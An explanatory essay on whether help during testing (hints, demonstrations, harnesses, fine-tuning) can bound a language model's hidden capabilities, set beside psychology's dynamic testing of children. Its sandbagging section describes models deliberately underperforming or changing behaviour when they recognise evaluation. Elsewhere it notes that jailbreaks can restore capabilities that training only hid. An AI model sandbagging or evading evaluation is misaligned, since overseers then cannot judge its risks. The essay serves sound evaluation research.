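# Assisted Testing of Language Models Before Release: Can It Bound Their Hidden Capabilities?

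## Hidden capabilities and why ordinary tests miss them

Assisted testing measures what a language model can do with help as well as without it. A tester scores the model on a set of tasks, supplies some help (a hint, a few worked examples, better tools, a little further training), scores it again on comparable tasks and treats the difference as information about the model. Psychologists have long tested people this way and call it dynamic testing. Developers want to know before they release a model whether it could help somebody do serious harm, but a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may still have the skill. If help raises the score, the unassisted test probably missed something. If a lot of help doesn't change the score, developers would like to conclude that nobody else will get more out of the model either. The central question in assisted testing is whether an assisted score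 can serve as a ceiling on what anyone can get out of the model. The answer depends on what it means for a model to have a capability.

### Language models and the ways of helping them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives high probability to the words that come next in that writing. A user then gives the model a prompt, which is text to continue, and software generates the continuation one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

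Elicitation is the general word for any procedure meant to make a model show a capability it already has. Testers can do this in several ways. Demonstrations are worked examples in the prompt, such as three solved equations before the one the tester wants solved, and they leave the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, a memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. Testers tend to call a scaffold a harness when it connects a model to a particular test.

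Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how to train a model and whether to deploy it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) points out that underestimating these capabilities could lead to a catastrophic decision.

### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

The same paper gives what it calls an informal account of capability. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs that represents the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself effectively supply the capability. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows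 no French could look up each word and copy the translation.

A model exhibits a capability when it uses that capability in response to the prompt it is given. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would elicit it, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor when such a prompt exists but that party does not know it. The same skill can therefore be hidden from an auditor and known to a hobbyist who has found the right wording by chance.

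Some recent work averages over prompts instead of looking for the best one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when a model's mean score, over a distribution $Q$ of questions and a distribution $P$ of prompts, stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau,$$

and when small rewordings do not disturb the result. Possession in the sense of Greenblatt and colleagues asks only that some reasonable prompt $p$ give a high mean over the questions. The two can come far apart. Suppose that one prompt in fifty lifts a model from 0% to 90% and the other forty-nine do nothing. The average over prompts is 1.8%, which looks like noise, and the best prompt gives 90%. For a product that strangers will use in ordinary ways the average is the more informative figure. For a test of dangerous skills it is the wrong one,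 since a person who wants the skill will search for the prompt that works and then keep using it.

The weak point of the definition is the word "reasonable", because there is no obvious sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable prompts. Many prompts fall between telling the model to act as a translator and giving it the full dictionary, such as a list of twenty common words, a few solved translations, or a note that French nouns in *-té* often correspond to English nouns in *-ty*. The note on endings supplies part of the skill and leaves the model to do the rest.

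On the conditional analysis of ability in philosophy, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. It is doubtful that a language model tries to do anything, but a less demanding condition can replace trying. A model has an ability if it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. A tester can check whether the output is directed at the task by varying the input. Changing *chien* to *chat* should change the answer from "dog" to "cat", while rewording the request should leave the answer the same. A model with a dictionary in its prompt would pass both checks, so the tester has to vary the dictionary as well. If a doctored entry gives *chien* as "teacup" and the model answers "teacup", the model was looking words up, at least in that case.

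*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) builds manipulations of this sort into its scores. For a task that depends on earlier steps, it records a model's success when the tester supplies nothing (natural capability), correct results for those steps (intrinsic capability), or false results (resilience capability). A low natural score with a high intrinsic score places the fault in the earlier steps. It does not show that the model can do the whole task, because the model has only completed the later steps after the tester supplied correct results for the earlier ones.

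### Three hard cases

A test can miss a capability when the grader rejects the format of a correct answer. For example, the test expects the letter B, the model writes out the text of option B, and an automatic checker marks it wrong. Under the definition, the model still has the capability, because a prompt could specify the format without revealing anything about the subject matter. The conclusion would be different if the format were part of the task. A program with a missing bracket does not run, so a tester who wants to know whether a model can write working programs is right to fail it. The tester therefore has to define the task before deciding whether the model can do it.

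A skill that appears only after fine-tuning on ten examples is harder to classify. On a strict reading of the definition, the model lacked the skill, because no prompt brought it out and the network that now succeeds has different weights. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would also classify the skill as absent, since it counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. Yet ten solved problems can hardly teach a model calculus, so most of the skill it shows afterwards must have been there before in some form. If the skill is using a ten-word code book, however, ten examples can teach all of it. Whether training revealed a capability or taught one therefore has to be measured separately, not inferred from the number of examples.

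Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers what someone could exploit by prompting a model through a company's interface, and what a misaligned model could itself exploit. They acknowledge that it leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit, which are available to anyone who has the weights or permission to fine-tune. This omission is serious if the developer intends to publish the weights. That developer needs a broader definition that includes a stated amount of training in the permitted help.

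Some limit on the amount of training is essential. An untrained network has random weights and outputs gibberish, but with enough data and computing it could learn to do almost anything that any network of its size can do. If a network possessed every capability it could gain through training, every untrained network would possess nearly all of them, and the word "capability" would be useless. In *Cognitive Development and Potential*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) asks whether even a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, could acquire any ability if it were properly "educated" and speed did not matter. Safety testers cannot ignore speed. In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) note that "potential ability" usually refers to how quickly and how probably a machine attains an ability, which depends on the environment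 in which it learns. By this measure, an untrained network and a model that needs only ten examples both have potential, but the model is far closer to having the ability. It therefore seems better for testers who use fine-tuning to ask how much training, and of what kind, the model would need to acquire the skill, and who could afford it.

### Reasons for a low score

A model can score low on a test for reasons other than lacking the capability. The easiest of these to fix are faults in format and marking. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from a single failed item, since the failure may come from an unstable generation, an ambiguous question or an error in extracting the answer. It recommends grouping items that share the same structured conditions and concluding that a capability is weak only when the failures form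 a consistent pattern across a group. This filters out accidental failures but not a fault that affects every item, such as a checker that rejects the model's usual way of writing fractions.

Task demands are a subtler problem. In developmental psychology, the term means the challenges of a test that are unrelated to the ability being studied. A child who knows the answer may fail because she misunderstands the question, forgets part of it or answers impulsively. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands also affect language models, and whether they affect weaker models more, as they do younger children.

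Hu and Frank tested 13 open models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and measured each ability by a more demanding and a less demanding method. For two kinds of reasoning, the demanding method required the model to write out the answer, and the easier one compared the probabilities the model assigned to a fixed set of answers. In one item, paraphrased here, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. For word prediction and grammar, the demanding method asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical, and the easier one read the probabilities of the words or sentences directly. Hu and Frank called the difference between the two results the demand gap. For the three tasks with right and wrong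 answers, they expressed it in log odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy $a$, which keeps differences near 0% and 100% from looking smaller than they are.

The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the chair-and-coat puzzles, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, which made the comparison harder to interpret. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly flat across sizes on several tasks, and Hu and Frank suspect this is because of its much smaller training set. They also followed a single model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. On both tasks tested, the less demanding method gave higher performance earlier in training.

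All of these were base models without fine-tuning, small by present standards, and each question-based test used only one wording, so the study is best read as showing that the effect exists. It also shows that easier test conditions can most help the models that look least able, so ranking models by unassisted score may exaggerate the differences between them.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found a related problem in the *n*-back memory test, where the subject receives a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. An earlier study had taken GPT-3.5's decline on the 2-back and 3-back versions as a sign of a limited working memory like that of humans. Hu and Lewis tested a range of open models and concluded that poor performance came at least partly from failing to understand the task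 and to keep following its rule.

A later paper, *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), tested seven models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on interpreting sentences while doing sums. Models were included only if they scored at least 70% on implausible sentences without the sums and at least 80% on easy sums in the combined task. Sentence constructions that a model could not handle without the sums were also dropped. This screening makes a fall in performance on the combined task much harder to attribute to a missing skill.

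### Refusal, weak tools and too few attempts

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, so a test of dangerous knowledge may record a refusal instead of an answer. The conditional analysis helps to separate refusal from inability. A model's overall success rate is the rate at which it attempts the task multiplied by its success rate when it does. A model that attempts 5% of requests and succeeds in 80% of those scores 4%, the same as a model that attempts every request and succeeds in 4%. The first model is far more capable when it tries, and anyone who gets around its refusals can use that capability. Ways around refusals are common. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which training meant to remove dangerous capabilities had often only hidden them, so that jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards) brought them back. Because people keep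 discovering new jailbreaks, Greenblatt and colleagues regard the current techniques as giving only a lower bound on what someone could elicit.

The method has two limits. A deliberately wrong answer looks like a real attempt, and the analysis would attribute a skill to the model even if nothing could overcome its refusal to use it.

Weak tools matter more as tasks grow longer. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark unrelated to dangerous skills. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes it as a test in which a model must explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan its moves without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two results for the same OpenAI model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard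 harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that with reasoning effort set to none, the model still reached 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its result at maximum reasoning in the standard one. Neither feature of the second harness, as ARC Prize describes them, carries information about the games, so on the definition above, the capability was the model's own and the standard harness obscured part of it. Much of the press then compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% in the standard harness, and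 so credited the new model with a difference that was partly due to the harness. Hu and Frank's gap shrank with model size, but a 37-point gap between harnesses in one of the strongest current models suggests that size does not eliminate the problem. In long tasks, the main difficulty seems to have shifted from understanding the question to retaining earlier work.

A test with too few attempts can make a task look impossible for a model that occasionally succeeds at it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability of solving a given question with a limited amount of computation. It sets a tiny threshold $\epsilon$, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher threshold $\delta$, above which the model solves the question reliably rather than by luck. Between the thresholds, results are erratic. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each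 independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.02$, that chance is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. Whether this counts as a capability depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. One success in fifty may be enough for someone who writes software and can run each version against a checker, but it is of little use to someone who must act on the answer without checking it.

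### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues consider two possibilities. A future model that has its own aims and is aware of its situation could behave safely under evaluation while concealing a dangerous capability. More simply, a company could hide its model's capabilities from outside auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. The first possibility has become less remote since they wrote. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the International AI Safety Report. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a drop in performance, and the finding is far from showing that models routinely sandbag.

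Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, needs separate treatment because trying more prompts may not expose it. A tester who suspects that a prompt was badly chosen can write ten others, any of which might reveal the capability. But if the model recognises that it is being tested, all ten may fail for the same reason, and the repeated failures will look like strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

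### What success and failure show

Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than failure. If a model performs well across representative inputs under one reasonable prompt, it has the capability, however often it fails under other prompts. But the success has to be genuine. One right answer to a four-option question is weak evidence because a guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model that has memorised the test questions has shown only memory. Testers can address these doubts by writing new questions.

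Showing that a model lacks a capability means showing that no reasonable prompt would bring it out, and nobody can try them all. The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on the probability $s$ that the search would uncover the capability if the model had it. If the search would never report a capability that was absent, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the capability is present by $1-s$. Starting from even odds, a failed search with $s = 0.5$ leaves a probability of 33%, and one with $s = 0.95$ leaves about 5%. A search can run for months on thousands of questions and still have a low $s$, in which case finding nothing barely changes the odds.

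Testers cannot read $s$ from the test results. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, which could have been mistaken for a common inability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in July 2026 after OpenAI switched on two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. This is a developer's account of a game it chose to show, but it illustrates how several failures can share one cause. Testers could not have told from the leaderboard alone that the search was weak. To estimate $s$, they need cases where they already know the capability is present, which is why some researchers deliberately build models that hide a skill.

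## Dynamic testing of people

Psychologists had trouble interpreting low scores long before anyone tested a language model. A child who does badly on a reasoning test may be poor at reasoning, but she may also have missed a year of school, speak another language at home or never have seen that kind of puzzle. An ordinary test, which psychologists call static, does little to separate these explanations. The examiner follows a script, gives no hints and does not tell the child which answers were right, because any help would count as measurement error. In dynamic testing, the examiner gives hints and feedback as part of the procedure.

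The idea is about a century old. In 1924, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike defined intelligence as the ability to learn and wanted tests to measure that ability (Kasal, 2025, *Revisiting Guthke's process-oriented concept of psychological assessment*). But most later work takes its theory from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

### The zone of proximal development

Vygotsky distinguished what a child can do alone from what she can do "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peer" (quoted in Du and Beckmann, 2024, *Dynamic testing of language learning aptitude*). He called the distance between these two levels the zone of proximal development. Tasks she can already do alone lie below the zone, and tasks she cannot do even with help lie above it.

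Suppose two eight-year-olds can each solve problems typical for their age. An adult then asks them leading questions and shows them how to begin. With this help, one child solves problems meant for eleven-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as problems for nine-year-olds. A static test gives both the same score, but the first child's zone of proximal development is three years wide and the second's is one. *Dynamic Assessment and its Potential for the Assessment of Reading Competence* (Dörfler, Golke and Artelt, 2009) explains that followers of Vygotsky expect this difference to show in the children's next developmental steps, since a child should soon be able to do alone what she can now do with help. Researchers can check that prediction by following the children.

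The width of the zone also depends on the helper. A more patient adult, or one who knew the subject better, might have helped the second child get as far as the first. A tester who wants to compare children therefore has to decide what help to give each one and how to score the response.

### Teaching between two tests

One common format is test-teach-retest, which Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2023), in *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills*, credit to the psychologist Milton Budoff. The child first takes a test without help, then learns strategies for that kind of problem in one or more teaching sessions. She then takes a second test, usually on another day and again without help, with new items that match the first set in type and difficulty. The gain is the second score minus the first. Separate sessions allow thorough teaching but take a lot of time. Some testers skip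 the first test and score only what the child does after the teaching, which is quicker but makes it impossible to calculate a gain.

The Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein developed a less standardised procedure, the Learning Potential Assessment Device. The examiner works with one child and decides from her responses what help to give next. If the child guesses before looking at all the options, the examiner may address the guessing before discussing the puzzle. Feuerstein believed that everyone, whatever their present level, could improve their thinking with the right guidance. He wanted the test to identify the faulty habits of thought behind a low score so that teachers could correct them.

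### Hints within the test

Joseph Campione and Ann Brown gave help during the test itself. When a child gets an item wrong, the examiner gives her the first hint on a fixed list and lets her try again. Each further mistake brings a more explicit hint, until she solves the item or the list runs out. Her score is the number of hints she needed, so a lower score is better.

To write such a list, the test designer has to know what makes an item hard. This is fairly well understood for puzzles made of figures, where difficulty often rises with the number of features, such as shape, colour and size, that the child must track. Dörfler and colleagues describe how designers build hints around those features. In the following item, invented for illustration, two features vary and the child has to name the missing figure.

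| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| white circle | grey square | black triangle |
| grey triangle | black circle | white square |
| black square | white triangle | ? |

The answer is a grey circle. A ladder of four hints might run as follows:

1. Look along each row. What changes from one figure to the next?
2. Two things change, the shape and the colour. Think about one of them at a time.
3. Every row has one circle, one square and one triangle. Which shape does the bottom row still need?
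4. It needs a circle. Every row also has one white, one grey and one black figure, and the bottom row already has black and white.

The first hint only directs the child's attention. The third reveals one of the two rules, and after the fourth she has little left to do except say "grey". A child who succeeds after the first hint could probably reason well enough but had not looked carefully, while one who needs all four has shown mainly that she can finish someone else's solution.

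The total number of hints can hide whether a child learned anything. Suppose two children each work through four items that share a rule. One needs three hints on the first item, one on the second and none after that, while the other needs one hint on every item. Both need four hints in total, but the first child seems to have learned the rule and applied it to new items, whereas the second needed the same help each time.

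Du and Beckmann separate the hints from the items that test the child. In their test, children work out an invented language from captioned pictures, starting with single words and ending with five-word sentences. The 36 items span four levels of complexity, each with three items that test the child without help and six that provide training. A child who makes a mistake goes to training items with graded hints and then returns to the test items. Her score reflects how much training she needed. Du and Beckmann have tried the test on only ten Chinese children, aged 9 to 13. Ten children are enough to check whether children understand the instructions, but far too few to show that the score predicts how well they learn languages.

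### Present skill and the ability to learn

Supporters of dynamic testing claim that help offsets poor schooling or an unfamiliar test format, so the assisted score better reflects what a child can already do. Kasal reports that the German psychologist Jürgen Guthke and his colleagues even asked whether a person's score after teaching might describe present ability better than the score before it, because the teaching makes up for unequal experience. Supporters also claim that a child's response to help measures how well she learns.

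The assisted score and the gain from teaching can rank the same children in opposite orders. Suppose one child goes from 11 to 14 out of 20 after teaching and another goes from 4 to 12. The first has the higher assisted score, but the second has the larger gain, 8 points compared with 3. A tester interested in present skill would use the assisted scores, and one interested in learning would use the gains.

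Even then, a tester cannot tell from the gain alone what caused it. The second child may have learned a new strategy, or the teaching may have cleared up a misunderstanding about the instructions. Some of her gain may also come from having taken a similar test before.

Some researchers separate present skill from learning in the statistical model they fit to the answers. Dörfler and colleagues set out a model in which person $v$ has an initial ability $\theta_v$ and a learning ability $\delta_v$, and item $i$ has a difficulty $\sigma_i$. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer without help is

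$$P(X_{vi}=1)=\frac{\exp\big(\theta_v+(i-1)\,\delta_v-\sigma_i\big)}{1+\exp\big(\theta_v+(i-1)\,\delta_v-\sigma_i\big)},$$

where $i-1$ counts the opportunities to learn that came before item $i$. If $\delta_v$ is zero, this becomes the usual model for a static test. Take a series of items that all have difficulty 0. A child with $\theta=0.5$ and $\delta=0$ has a 62% chance on every item. A child with $\theta=-1$ and $\delta=0.3$ has a 27% chance on the first item but has caught up by the sixth, and from the seventh onwards she is ahead. Studies of tests with built-in hints found that a model with two correlated abilities fitted the answers better than a model with one, which is some reason to think that initial skill and learning within the test really do differ.

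Researchers have not agreed on a name for the second ability. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, list learning ability, learning potential, cognitive modifiability and trainability among the terms, and warn that if the terms differ in meaning, each needs its own kind of evidence. It may also be more than one ability. In a 1993 study that Dörfler and colleagues describe, children's learning curves differed between reading and spelling, and the researchers found no sign of a general learning ability.

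### How much assisted scores add to prediction

The obvious test of either claim is whether assisted scores predict how children do later. In *Dynamic Testing*, an influential early review, Grigorenko and Sternberg (1998) examined how well the literature supported the claims made for each approach. They were broadly encouraging but criticised the field for vague concepts, questionable measurement and procedures that took too long.

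Ten years later Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies, and others have since summarised their result in different ways. Wood and colleagues cite the review as showing that dynamic tests predict better than static ones. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two kinds of score correlated about equally well with later achievement, but that dynamic scores explained some additional variation in it when researchers used both. This second finding is the one that matters to a school that already has static scores.

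Researchers usually express how well tests predict children's later scores as a share of variance, meaning how much of the spread in those scores the tests account for. Suppose that static tests explain 40% of the variance in later reading and that adding a dynamic test raises this to 49%. That gain of nine percentage points raises the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.63 to 0.70. The predictions are better, but they will still often be wrong for individual children.

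Dixon and colleagues collected 18 reading studies, published between 1992 and 2020, that measured this addition. The dynamic tests covered phonological awareness (hearing and handling the separate sounds in words), decoding (turning letters into sounds) or morphological awareness (recognising meaningful parts of words, such as endings).

| Later outcome | Dynamic test | Variance added to static tests |
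|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading words | phonological awareness, decoding | 1–21% |
| Fluency in reading words | phonological awareness, decoding | typically 1–9% |
| Reading comprehension | morphological awareness | 4–33.4% |
| Reading comprehension | decoding (one test) | 1% |
| Accuracy and fluency in reading made-up words | learning to pair items with made-up words (one task) | 6% |

These are ranges across studies, not averages, so the upper ends are a poor guide to what a tester should expect. They also depend on each study's static tests, because a weak set of static tests leaves more for the dynamic test to explain. The median study had 120 children, and Dixon and colleagues want future studies to follow children for longer.

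In the largest recent synthesis, Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2024) combined 192 simple correlations from 35 studies. The average correlation between dynamic tests of word-reading skills and measures of word reading was 0.49, or about 24% of the variance. Static tests do about as well on their own. Wood and colleagues' 2023 preprint cites a survey of nearly 300 studies in which static kindergarten tests correlated with later word reading at 0.50 for letter knowledge, 0.53 for decoding and 0.42 for awareness of individual sounds. The comparison is rough, since many of the dynamic tests were given at about the same time as the reading tests. Still, it fits Dixon and colleagues' account of the 2008 review better than the claim that dynamic tests are clearly superior.

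The 2024 meta-analysis found stronger correlations for children aged four to seven than for those aged eight and nine, probably because of a floor effect. Most children who are only beginning to learn to read score close to zero on a static reading test, so it cannot predict which of them will do better. Hints and teaching spread out their scores. After a few years of school, children's unassisted scores already differ, so a dynamic test adds less.

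The content of the test matters at least as much. A study of 171 children by Gellert and Elbro, which the preprint includes, used two tests in the test-teach-retest format. Scores on learning which unfamiliar symbols stood for which sounds correlated at 0.21 with later reading, while scores on learning to read made-up words written in such symbols correlated at 0.66. *Dynamic Assessment of Reading Difficulties* cites a similar finding by Hamers and colleagues that a learning test with reading content was more closely related to reading results than an IQ test or a general learning test was. A child's response to help with reading seems informative mainly about reading.

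This complicates another of the preprint's findings, that tests with graduated prompts correlate more strongly with reading than test-teach-retest tests do. Many of the test-teach-retest results come from tasks that involve matching symbols to sounds, which predict reading poorly in either format. Some of the apparent advantage of graduated prompts may therefore be due to the skills those tests happened to cover rather than to the format.

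Defenders of dynamic testing have another explanation for its modest predictive power. Elliott and colleagues imagine Olivia, a girl who struggles at school and scores low on static tests, but whose dynamic test suggests a great deal of untapped potential. If her schooling stays the same, that potential is unlikely to show, and the prediction will probably fail. How well a dynamic test predicts therefore depends on the education that follows it. This is fair, but it also lets supporters blame the school for every failed prediction. A better check would be to give extra teaching both to children with large gains on the dynamic test and to children with small ones, and see whether those with large gains benefit more.

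Elliott and colleagues think dynamic assessment is mainly valuable for guiding teaching, although they concede that its support still comes mostly from case studies. A newer review, *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (2026), reaches a similar position, finding some evidence that dynamic tests predict outcomes but less evidence that using them helps children.

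### Standardised and tailored help

The oldest dispute in the field is about how closely the examiner should follow a script. If every child gets the same hints in the same order, a difference in their scores reflects a difference between the children. But the hints may not suit a particular child. In the puzzle above, three of the four hints depend on the word "row", so a child who does not know the word will use up all the hints and score as a slow learner. An examiner working in Feuerstein's way would probably notice the trouble and run a finger along the figures. But another examiner might not notice, or might give away the answer, and then nobody could tell whether two children's results differed because of the children or the examiners.

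According to Wood and colleagues, the 2008 review found that scripted tests predicted later achievement better than unscripted ones across several subjects. Unscripted tests may still suit a teacher who wants to know how to help one child, because she doesn't need to compare that child with anyone.

Many researchers choose the kind of help to suit the purpose of the test. Du and Beckmann argue that schools need standardised help when they select pupils or share out scarce support, because they have to compare the pupils. Elliott and colleagues draw a related distinction between dynamic testing, which focuses on the test, and dynamic assessment, which focuses on the teaching that follows. Schools have not widely adopted Feuerstein's own device, which Elliott and colleagues attribute partly to language that teachers found inaccessible and concepts that were not clear enough.

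As a compromise, a computer program can choose the next item and hint based on the child's last answer, so that children receive different help under one fixed rule. This makes the results easier to compare and removes the differences between examiners. But the program can only choose from hints already written, so a child who does not know what a row is may still not get the help they need.

### No ceiling on later learning

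Dynamic tests measure what a child did with one kind of help over a few hours or days, not the most she could ever achieve. A different teacher or another month might have taken her further, and Feuerstein's theory predicts that further teaching will. Vygotsky's term "potential development" may sound like an upper limit, and some researchers' wording encourages this reading. Du and Beckmann, for instance, write of detecting a learner's "maximum potential".

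The studies of prediction also do not test for a ceiling. A correlation depends on how children score relative to one another, not on how much they all improve. If every child in a study later scored exactly ten points above her assisted score, the correlation would be perfect even though every child had passed the level she reached with help. The statistical model above has no ceiling either. Taken literally, it implies that any child with a positive learning ability will eventually solve items of any difficulty, so it can only describe the brief learning that happens during the test. Psychologists use these scores to estimate which children will do well and which will need support, and for that they do not need to know the most that any child could learn.

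## Ways of helping a language model during a test

A tester can help a language model in ways that would be impossible with a child. She can give it the same problem a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, connect it to a search engine, or retrain it overnight. The common forms of help, in rough order of how much they supply, are a clearer format, more attempts, hints, demonstrations, feedback, tools and scaffolds, and fine-tuning. A gain from a clearer format is good evidence that the unassisted test missed a skill, because the help added almost nothing, but a gain from fine-tuning is much harder to interpret. The order is only rough because a careless hint can contain the whole answer, while fine-tuning on a few dozen examples may only teach the model the expected format.

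### An invented example

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 tasks and it solves 80. She then teaches it with solved problems of the same kind and gives it the 200 tasks again. This time it solves 104. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Solved after teaching | Failed after teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved unassisted** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| **Failed unassisted** | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| **Total** | 104 | 96 | 200 |

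The model solved 80 of the 200 tasks (40%) without help and 104 (52%) with it, a gain of 12 percentage points. This is a net gain, because with help the model solved 36 tasks it had failed before and failed 12 it had solved before. Someone who wants to misuse the model can try each task both with and without help, so the 116 tasks (58%) it solved at least once may matter more than the 104 it solved with help. Some of the 36 might have been solved on a second try without help, which only a comparison with further unassisted runs could show. The gain also has a margin of error.

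The model failed 84 tasks both times. These may be beyond its ability, but how strongly the failures support that conclusion depends on the help it had.

### Clearer formats and more attempts

A better test format should not supply any subject matter. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an open model called 801-30B-A3B and tested copies saved during training. They used several formats: a bare question, a question after some worked examples, and a comparison of the probabilities the model gave to candidate answers. The highest-scoring format on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changed during training, so Cai and colleagues used the best score on each benchmark as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling".

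That name is too strong, since another format might raise the score further. The best of several scores also tends to be too high. If a model's true score is 50 under each of four formats and each measurement is typically off by two points, the best of the four will average about 52.

Changing a question's format can give away the answer by narrowing the options. A model that cannot solve an equation may still pick the right solution from a list of four by substituting each into the equation. Its higher score would then show that it can check an answer, which is a different skill from finding one.

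Extra attempts add no information about the task, so if they raise a model's score, this suggests that the model has the skill but uses it unreliably. However, a tester who uses the answer key to pick out the successful attempt is supplying the answer herself. Even a model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

### Hints and guided subtasks

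Testers often sort hints for language models into levels of increasing help, much as Campione and Brown did for children. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on attacking 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. In the web tasks, the lowest level gave the system only the application's address. The next level added which pages had vulnerabilities, and the highest added the type of each vulnerability. In the network tasks, the levels ranged from a single entry address, to a map of the network, to specific known vulnerabilities and further hints.

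GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The gain on the web tasks suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the weak points. The higher scores do not measure what the system could do on its own, because the hints gave it information it would otherwise have had to find. They may still be the right scores for assessing some threats, since an attacker who has read a public report of a vulnerability starts with much the same information.

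Whether a hint gives away the answer depends on what the test is for. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) put models in the position of a new employee and withheld facts they needed, such as a password or an instruction known only to a simulated colleague. The model had to search the files or ask. A hint containing the password would ruin a test of whether the model can find things out, but it would be part of the set-up in a test of what the model does once it has access.

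A tester who wants to measure the effect of a hint has to hold everything else fixed. *CompMat-Bench* (2026) does this for 94 tasks in computational materials science. Each task has a full prompt, which explains the method, and a reduced prompt, which omits any advice on method that the grader does not check, so the same grader can mark both. In 42 of the tasks there was nothing to omit, and the two prompts are identical. An average over all 94 tasks would therefore understate the effect. If advice raised scores by 20 points on the other 52 tasks, the overall gain would be only about 11 points.

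Some researchers screen hints for leaks. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) uses hints to train models in mathematics, and its scoring guide gives the lowest mark for minimality to hints that reveal the answer or key numbers. For the equation $2x + 3 = 9$, "undo the addition first" would score well and "$2x = 6$" would score badly. *HintEval* (2025) scores each hint for answer leakage. It discarded hints that scored above 0.8, leaving 2,214 of 2,500. In a trial, people answered 89 of 500 questions without hints. With hints, they answered 312 of 401 that they had missed.

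Checking hints one by one can miss what they reveal together. Suppose the answer is 15 and the hints are that the number is between 10 and 20, is a multiple of 3, and is odd. No single hint gives the answer, but 15 is the only number that fits all three.

Tailoring hints to the learner seems to make leaks more likely. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) compared prepared hints with hints that language models adapted to the learner's answers. Across 18 models, the adapted hints leaked the answer significantly more often and did worse on every measure except readability. The paper attributes this mainly to the poor quality of the wrong answers used to steer the hints. The gap was smaller in larger models. The choice between scripted and tailored help has long been disputed for children too.

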